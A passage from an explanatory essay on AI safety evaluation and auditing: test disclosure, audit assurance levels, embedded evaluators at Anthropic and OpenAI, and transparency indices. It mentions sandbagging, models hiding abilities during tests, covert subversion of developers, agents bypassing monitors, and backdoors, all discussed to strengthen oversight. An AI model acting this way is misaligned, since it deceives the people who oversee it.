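Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card also includes a report by METR on the model's capabilities. METR's summary of its June tests on the earlier Mythos 5 is a good example of stating what a test could not show. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on its abilities, but reported that the tasks were not hard enough to do this. It also disclosed that Anthropic had shared only a small amount of additional information, so readers can tell that the conclusions depend mainly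 on METR's own tests.

### Evaluation Cards

Readers would find these facts more easily if every report presented them the same way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for test results, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Its software compiles the records from existing databases, so developers do not have to fill in another form.

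The software first works out exactly what a score refers to. For example, a reader might see a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The record traces this to accuracy on the advanced section of one test, MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The software then answers four questions:

- Did the testers publish the settings that someone would need to repeat the test?
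- How complete is the documentation of the test itself?
- Did the developer or an outsider report the score, and what are the test's known risks?
- Do scores from different sources disagree, and did their set-ups differ?

The software shows researchers a list of the missing settings and gives policymakers a sentence explaining that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. It doesn't assign grades because its designers want to make gaps visible without enforcing a standard.

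Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5 per cent of the scores they examined lacked at least one basic setting. The model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary between runs, was often missing. For 98.2 per cent of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported results. Scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of the 181 measurements that several organisations had reported.

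The software covers only part of what a safety report needs. It applies the same 5 per cent threshold to every test, even though two runs of a test with few questions can easily differ by more than that by chance. The designers' full framework also covers overlap and test awareness, but the software includes only information that testers are likely to publish already.

It also cannot find tests that a developer ran but never mentioned. Testers can guard against this by preregistering, which means publishing a plan before they start so that others can check whether all the planned results appeared. The software has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field was empty for every test in the collection.

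### Would fuller reports only be longer?

System cards are already long. The one for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' website *Model Cards*. Judging by the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about two pages concern prompt injection, which are mostly what the shop needs, and nearly 30 concern how well monitors can follow the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz, who reads system cards regularly, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that he skips much of the material because it looks exactly as expected, but he accepts that developers have to include it in case something goes wrong.

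If a report gave only a few numbers, readers could easily compare models but would learn little about the tests. The trading card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives the model 99 for capability without much detail on how anyone tested it. Updates that describe only what has changed would save regular readers time, but new readers would have to find the older documents.

The facts that change a score's meaning need not take up much room. The shop could describe its test like this:

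> Over three days from 12 September 2026, two outside specialists tried to mislead refund-reader 2.1 with the spam filter off. They wrote 200 emails based on 25 distinct attacks, and the model misread none. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent if each email counts as an independent trial, or up to 11 per cent if only each attack does. We found no similar emails in our training data, but we could not check the data used to train the original model. We paid the specialists, and we report all the results. Nobody checked whether the model detected that it was being tested.

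A developer could put a paragraph like this beside each important result and move the prompts, settings and full tables to an appendix. Most readers would never open the appendix, but they would benefit if a few specialists did. cheema could point out what was missing from Anthropic's 43 per cent figure because Anthropic had published its definition of test awareness and its scoring scale.

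## Independent checks that use confidential information

The shop's account of its test leaves out the wording of the 200 emails. A specialist would want to read them to judge how hard the two testers had tried. But if one of the emails had fooled the model, publishing it would have shown a dishonest customer exactly what to write. Developers of large models face this conflict over much of what an evaluator would like to see.

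### When openness helps and when it hurts

The classic argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The redesigned refund assistant meets a similar standard. A thief who reads its code learns to ask for less than £100, but the money still goes to the card that paid for the order. If the shop's safety depended on keeping the rules secret, one resentful former employee could defeat it by revealing them.

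Openness also lets more people look for faults. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing them privately. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, also thinks outside scientists would weigh safety against speed differently, because a loss of control over AI would harm them too and they gain much less than a company's employees do from going faster.

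The argument for secrecy starts from Kerckhoffs's exception for the key, which can stay secret because its users can change it whenever they like. But when someone finds a wording that defeats a model's safeguards, replacing those safeguards takes months of retraining, and a slightly different wording may defeat the new ones. Kerckhoffs's rule therefore suits the code around a model much better than the model itself.

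| Information | Stronger case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security policies, such as who may approve a release | Openness | Attackers gain little, and outsiders can hold the company to its policy |
| Test methods | Mostly openness | Readers need them to interpret a score, but the exact questions may have to stay private so that later models do not train on them |
| Safeguard details | Depends on the detail | The public can know that a filter exists and how long testers took to defeat it. The score at which it blocks a request would help an attacker stay just below it |
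| Working attacks | Secrecy until there is a fix | For a learned fault a fix may never come, so the company can publish a description and a success rate instead |
| Weights of a closed model | Secrecy | Nobody can recall a copy or repair it |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell whether it was withheld for the first reason, which protects the public, or the second, which mainly protects the company.

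### The argument that publication is not enough

Audits offer a way around this conflict. A company shows its confidential evidence to independent experts, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they safely can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for auditing the most capable AI systems. It defines an audit as a thorough outside check of whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet accepted standards. Auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information" to do this.

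Brundage and colleagues begin with the gaps in published documents, such as missing test conditions and unreported bad results. They think companies should publish more, but some details are legitimately confidential and others mean little to non-experts. The public therefore has to rely on a company's own judgement of its product while the company is trying to release it quickly and beat its rivals. Other industries have learned to distrust such self-assessment. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and potential buyers under controlled terms, and Brundage and colleagues see no reason in principle why AI developers could not do the same.

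The gap between public and private knowledge is expected to widen. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where no outsider can test them. They already withhold details of how someone might use a model to help build biological or nuclear weapons. More capable models may also hide their abilities during tests, which would make their visible answers less reliable evidence of what they can do.

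In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low because of later evidence, including its own tests. The miscount was a small error, but the public would have had little chance of finding it.

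*Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if developers took the paper's advice. That is a reason to look closely at the proposal's details, though the argument about omissions does not depend on who makes it.

The proposal covers developers of leading closed models but not companies that only build on them. The shop could hire someone to audit its refund limits and access controls, but Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company like the shop is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

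### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" could describe anything from a week of testing to a year of inspections. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information about a particular system | Much of what the company provides is accurate | Mainly how that system behaves | Yes: the best existing practice |
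| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including about the company as a whole | Less of what the company says is accurate | How well the company manages its risks, as well as how its systems behave | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Enough to check more claims directly, across all relevant systems and processes | Little beyond what the auditor cannot yet check | Company-wide findings that can uncover subtle errors | No |
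| AAL-4 | Enough to test the evidence itself for falsification | Not even that the company is honest | No deception large enough to matter has occurred | No |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a baseline for every developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few most advanced developers.

For example, a developer might claim that an automated monitor reads the reasoning of every AI agent its staff use. At the first level, auditors might run the monitor on transcripts the developer selects and report how much misbehaviour it catches. At the second, they would choose the transcripts themselves and interview the people who respond to alerts, who might mention a team whose agents bypass the monitor. At the third, they would compare the developer's list of agents with what is running on its computers. At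 the fourth, their conclusion would have to hold even if managers had falsified both the list and the computers' records.

The last step is so hard because the auditors have to prove a negative. Even if a signed log proves that a certain training run happened as described, other runs could have taken place on machines the auditors never heard of. The trusted hardware described earlier could be part of a solution, but it is still often impractical for training large models. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make the top two levels possible.

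### What each kind of access reveals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the auditor's access limits how good an audit can be. They distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access covers the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the model. They concluded that auditors should disclose which kind they had, since readers cannot otherwise interpret the results.

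Testers who can only query a model find only the failures they manage to provoke. Queries work well for measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests or misreads hostile emails, but poorly for finding a backdoor. If the backdoor's trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million queries a day would take about 2,700 years.

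Testers learn more from querying a model if they can also read its raw reasoning, which companies usually hide from customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave several outside organisations this access to GPT-5, and that it helped them identify cases of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

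With access to a model's **weights**, an auditor can search for attacks by calculating how a small change to each part of an input would move the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing at wordings. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether a safeguard has removed dangerous knowledge or only suppressed it, as in the earlier experiments on unlearning. The auditor can do this work on a secure computer at the company's premises, without taking a copy of the weights away.

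**Training records** help explain why a model behaves as it does. They can show that test questions were in the training data, that a dataset came from a poisoned source, or that training rewarded cheating. The last matters most for agents. A test of the finished model may show that it cheats, but the records can show when in training it began cheating and what was being rewarded at the time.

Staff interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as whether managers pressed a safety team to sign off early, who can overrule an alert, and which records are missing. They are also the easiest evidence to distort, because employees may be mistaken or afraid to speak. It is best for auditors to treat what employees say as a lead and look for documents that confirm it.

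Another reason to look beyond the model, according to Apollo Research, is that many risks depend as much on the controls around it, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. Direct tests of those controls have found weaknesses that nobody could have found by talking to Claude or ChatGPT. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. That autumn, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI for three weeks, and they also found several vulnerabilities.

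Every evaluator who holds confidential information becomes another target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. To limit the possible damage, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename (METR, 2026).

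### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, both familiar from earlier tests; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

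| Evaluator and host | Work | Who publishes | What the host may remove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments across the company | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Any non-public information, in METR's first report on the pace of research | METR took no payment for that report, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developer | Apollo Research, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI's 2025 policy is to offer all assessors payment or free model use |
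| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned | METR | Confidential information | METR lives on donations and accepts free model use from companies |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce, but only about released models | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs |
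| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Goodfire, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | OpenAI's 2025 policy, as for Apollo Research |

These terms clearly improve on those OpenAI published a year earlier. The 2025 contracts it quoted required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication and kept the contract terms confidential. Now OpenAI can request redactions and delays, and the evaluators can explain how the restrictions affected them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement.

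Restrictions on what evaluators can publish still matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms for interviewing OpenAI staff. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI was already giving outsiders deeper access when a safety question required it, so the main change is that outsiders now work inside the company.

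Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish the results. Apollo Research considers internal use a source of some of the most severe risks, since a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor long before any release. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about the model where the danger may be greatest. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

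METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because it covers the company as well as its models. The Transluce pilot is nearer to AAL-1.

### METR's first reports from inside Anthropic

Two reports that METR published on 5 November show what readers gain from such access. For one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

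The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. Redactions are not always this extensive. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

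The other was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a true value above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

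Anthropic's public statement was accurate but gave a firmer impression than the private evidence supported. Audits are well suited to catching this kind of problem because the auditor can correct the impression without revealing the confidential figures.

### Can an invited auditor be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

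The point about staffing has some merit. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. That is enough to investigate one question well but not to monitor a whole company.

METR's need for access seems a bigger threat to its independence than its need for money. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could offend Anthropic without putting its finances at risk. But if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose evidence it could not get elsewhere, and it might soften a criticism to avoid that, perhaps without noticing.

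METR's record is partly reassuring. It has publicly called one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequately supported and questioned whether the company had crossed a warning threshold, but in both cases it agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. The harder test will come when an evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, the right to publish a warning would not let METR stop the company from using the model.

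Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should give it less weight as an independent check.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people moving between companies and auditors wait out a cooling-off period, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. These measures would make auditors less dependent on the company's goodwill, but as long as audits are voluntary, the company can still end the relationship. Cotra proposes a remedy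 that doesn't need a supervisor, which is for evaluators to publish their evidence and methods so that other scientists can tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. The redactions in November show how easily a company can weaken that check.

### Checklists and findings that go out of date

An audit can also fail by being too easy to pass. If the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own policy, the company can write an undemanding one. The UK code leaves similar room by letting each company set its own tolerance for risk. Brundage and colleagues list this danger among the challenges they consider most urgent. They want auditors to choose their own measures and to change the scope when they find something unexpected.

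Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company makes a public set of claims covering all the important questions. An auditor could therefore verify everything a company says and still miss the main risk. Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence.

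OpenAI's agreements include both assessments of specific claims and investigations in which the assessor chooses what to examine. Apollo Research will assess four claims, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim is precise enough to be useful, since a single clear case would refute it, but finding no case would prove only that such attempts are rare or well hidden. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. When nobody yet knows how to measure a risk, an assessor with that freedom is more likely to find something the company had not thought to make a claim about.

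Even a thorough audit describes systems as they were when the auditors examined them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models, the surrounding software and the uses they permit. METR's November review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. Evaluators who stay inside a company can notice changes as they happen, but their readers still have to wait for the analysis, the company's review and any redactions.

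Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when one of them no longer holds. Slow-changing matters such as governance would be reviewed periodically. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would continuously check the parts that change fastest. An auditor of the refund assistant could state that the findings lapse if the shop replaces the reading model, raises the £100 limit or starts accepting photographs. For customers to learn of such a change, the shop would have to announce it or let the auditor's software detect it.

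## How far current practice falls short

Few companies have given auditors as much access as Anthropic and OpenAI have. To study the rest of the industry, researchers count what companies publish or ask engineers how they work. Both methods yield useful figures, but neither directly shows whether a product would withstand an attack.

### What 13 developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored large AI developers on their disclosures since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on which companies build other products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a company's flagship model, 30 cover the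 model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

Seven companies filled in their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. The companies could then correct or add to the answers, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

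The mean score was 40.69, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

| Company | Score | Change since 2024 | Who compiled the report | Flagship's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company | Open |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers | Closed |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company | Closed |
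| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers | Open |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers | Closed |

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages in it. On average, they earned 15 per cent of the available points in this category, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. Averages were also low for how people use the models (25 per cent), the computing power behind the models (26 per cent) and the models' impact (29 per cent).

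Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time of release. Three reported how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

A company earns as much for reporting how much water it used in training as for explaining how it prevents theft of its weights, so the total is not a security score. Seven indicators on monitoring after release come closer to secure-by-design practice. They include bug bounties, a policy for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers and incident reporting. The average score on these indicators was 43 per cent, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero.

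The figures are also getting old, since they describe models that were current in the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. In July 2026 the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest, and there seems to be no 2026 edition.

### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* presents the results, but the 2024 and 2025 averages measure different things. Only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged from 2024. Another 55 were new, and the researchers reworked the remaining 36, making several stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

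Participation also fell. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, while Stanford CRFM puts the 2025 figure at 30 per cent. This matters because companies that write their own reports can reveal things no outsider would find. The seven that did so in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Part of that difference probably reflects how open the companies already were, since those unwilling to write a report may be less willing to disclose information in general.

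It is fairer to compare only the nine companies that appear in both editions. Their scores in the table fell by five or six points on average, about a third of the headline drop. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without them, the average fall is less than two points, because the gains at IBM and Writer roughly cancel the losses at Meta and OpenAI. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the 2025 indicators were stricter and companies received sample answers for the first time. IBM's answers mostly follow the samples' format.

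Specific facts that companies stopped disclosing are better evidence of decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 neither company disclosed this information. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Disclosure has clearly fallen at some of the most influential developers, but the index does not establish a fall of 17 points across the industry.

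### Open weights without open records

Developers that release open models are not necessarily transparent in other ways. The five open developers averaged 50 points for transparency, against 35 for the eight closed ones, but IBM accounts for most of that lead, and without it the open average drops to 39. Wan and colleagues found that the open developers form two very different groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more influential, averaged 30. Writer, a closed developer, scored 72.

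Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in newer models. It compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which asks for a "data recipe", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. None of the sixteen releases included one. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it had little reason to exaggerate this shortcoming.

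The sixteen are a selection, and fuller disclosure is possible. Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model.

Open weights let a deployer test a model, but the deployer needs open records to find out what it was trained on. If the shop with the refund assistant downloads an open model, it can run its 200 hostile emails against the model as often as it likes, or hire a specialist to search the weights for attacks. But it cannot find out whether the developer trained the model on the poisoned gardening forum. This gap affects many products because open models are now heavily used. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights.

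### Agents come with little safety information

A developer's documents describe its model, but customers increasingly buy agents, whose tools and permissions matter as much as the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It records 45 facts about each, including its price and emergency stop, using only public information and correspondence with the companies.

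No information could be found for 17 per cent of all entries and 56 per cent of safety entries (135 of 240). Safety information was missing most often for agents sold to businesses, at 66 per cent of entries, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants.

| Safety information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or a programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Isolation from the rest of the computer or network documented | 9 |
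| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party documented | 3 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |

Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a customer can usually find a system card for the underlying model. However, that card cannot show what happens when somebody connects the model to a refund tool. Developers published task performance scores for nine of the agents, but often without safety test results.

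Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents. They wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" where they had confirmed that something did not exist, a distinction that is easy to miss in a summary of the figures. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They searched only in English and Mandarin. Just one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a documented safety framework, but according to the AI Agent Index website, the others may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

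The selection favours well-known products from large companies and leaves out specialised agents, such as those that only write code or analyse legal documents. A small company's refund assistant would not qualify, so readers cannot tell from the index whether its documentation is better or worse than the average here.

### What practitioners know and do

Public documents contain little about daily work, so other researchers have asked the people who do it. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

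Many of these teams already limit what their agents can do. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. About half the agents serve the company's own employees, and teams said in interviews that they often release an agent internally first because mistakes do less harm there. Teams set these limits mainly to make the agent reliable, but the limits also reduce the harm an agent can do if a hostile email misleads it.

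Testing is less systematic. Three-quarters of the teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing how versions performed with real users. A team without a fixed set of tests has no routine way to notice when a model update makes its agent easier to mislead. Teams also put output quality and correctness ahead of security, even though 69 per cent of the agents retrieve confidential data.

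The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and through events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and chose to study agents that had reached users. All the answers are self-reported. The researchers ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Reading an agent's code avoids relying on self-reports. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examines four open-source agents for protections that operating systems have long used, such as isolation and least privilege. Each agent had some of these protections, but none had all of them. The researchers conclude that combining what the four already do would improve security without new research. Four agents are too few to represent the market, but the finding suggests that slow adoption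 of known methods is part of the problem.

**Knowledge.** Security specialists seem more likely than machine-learning specialists to worry about attacks on models, though the recent evidence is thin. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, a survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report that concern about such attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

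The second half of that result means very little with only 12 participants. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed, was 0.056 in one of the two tests for a machine-learning background and 0.035 in one of the tests for a security background. These values are close, although they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. The researchers also recruited partly at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, where concern about security is common. Two older studies that Kakkad and colleagues cite provide better support. One, based on interviews at 28 organisations, found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. The other found that 72 practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats and prioritised making their products work.

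The people who handle models are often not security specialists. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. Only nine of those 53 named cybersecurity as their main field. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

Structured methods can make up for some missing knowledge. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners tried three threat-modelling methods for products that use generative AI. They said the methods' most valuable findings were prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information. One participant said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The highest-rated method came with software and a catalogue of threats specific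 to generative AI. All three did worst on threats that arise from how people and organisations use a product. The study measured how useful participants found the methods, not whether their products became more secure.

Practitioners in several studies could not get the information they needed from suppliers. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry. One could not assure clients that the company's AI systems were secure, because its own vendors gave it no such assurance. One also complained that an existing ISO standard ignored threats specific to AI. Product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) likewise named the lack of transparency about foundation models as a barrier to using them responsibly. The disclosure scores therefore matter for security, because a deployer cannot complete its threat model when a developer has not described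 its training data.

Some obstacles lie inside the company. *Organization Matters* (2025) found that organisational resistance and inertia held back red teamers, who attack their own organisation's AI products to find weaknesses. It recommends involving them throughout development instead of treating their work as an isolated security task. Participants in the threat-modelling study similarly wanted the results to feed into the issue trackers and security reviews they already used, since a threat that never enters the issue tracker is unlikely to get an owner.

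A lack of tools used to be another obstacle. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) describes an industry meeting in September 2024 where one participant said that verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author was an open problem. Sigstore's model-signing tool now does this, but Nguyen and colleagues found no common pattern of such checks in open-source code.

Developers also face difficulties other than security. Mozilla reports a survey of 1,411 developers in which 26 per cent named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge in using open models, and 27 per cent named the cost of computing. Because the first answer combines three concerns, the share worried about security may be smaller than 26 per cent. The survey also measures only what developers find difficult, so a developer who has never thought about prompt injection would not list it.

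The best sampling covers businesses that use AI rather than those that make it. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) collected answers between August and December 2025. According to a summary by the business advice site nibusinessinfo, 31 per cent of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24 per cent of those had security measures to manage the risks. The 24 per cent figure overstates the shortfall, because businesses that are only considering AI have nothing to protect yet, but it still supports the argument for secure defaults.

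### Does silence mean weak security?

Some of the empty entries reflect tests that companies ran but did not publish, so counting them does not show that most AI products are insecure. For example, HubSpot, which sells software to businesses, had an outside company try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results.

Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration that they would secure their model weights, but researchers found that 11 of them had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time because the index had asked. The two groups only partly overlap. Still, some companies had probably been protecting their weights without disclosing it, since they are unlikely to have built these protections just to answer a questionnaire.

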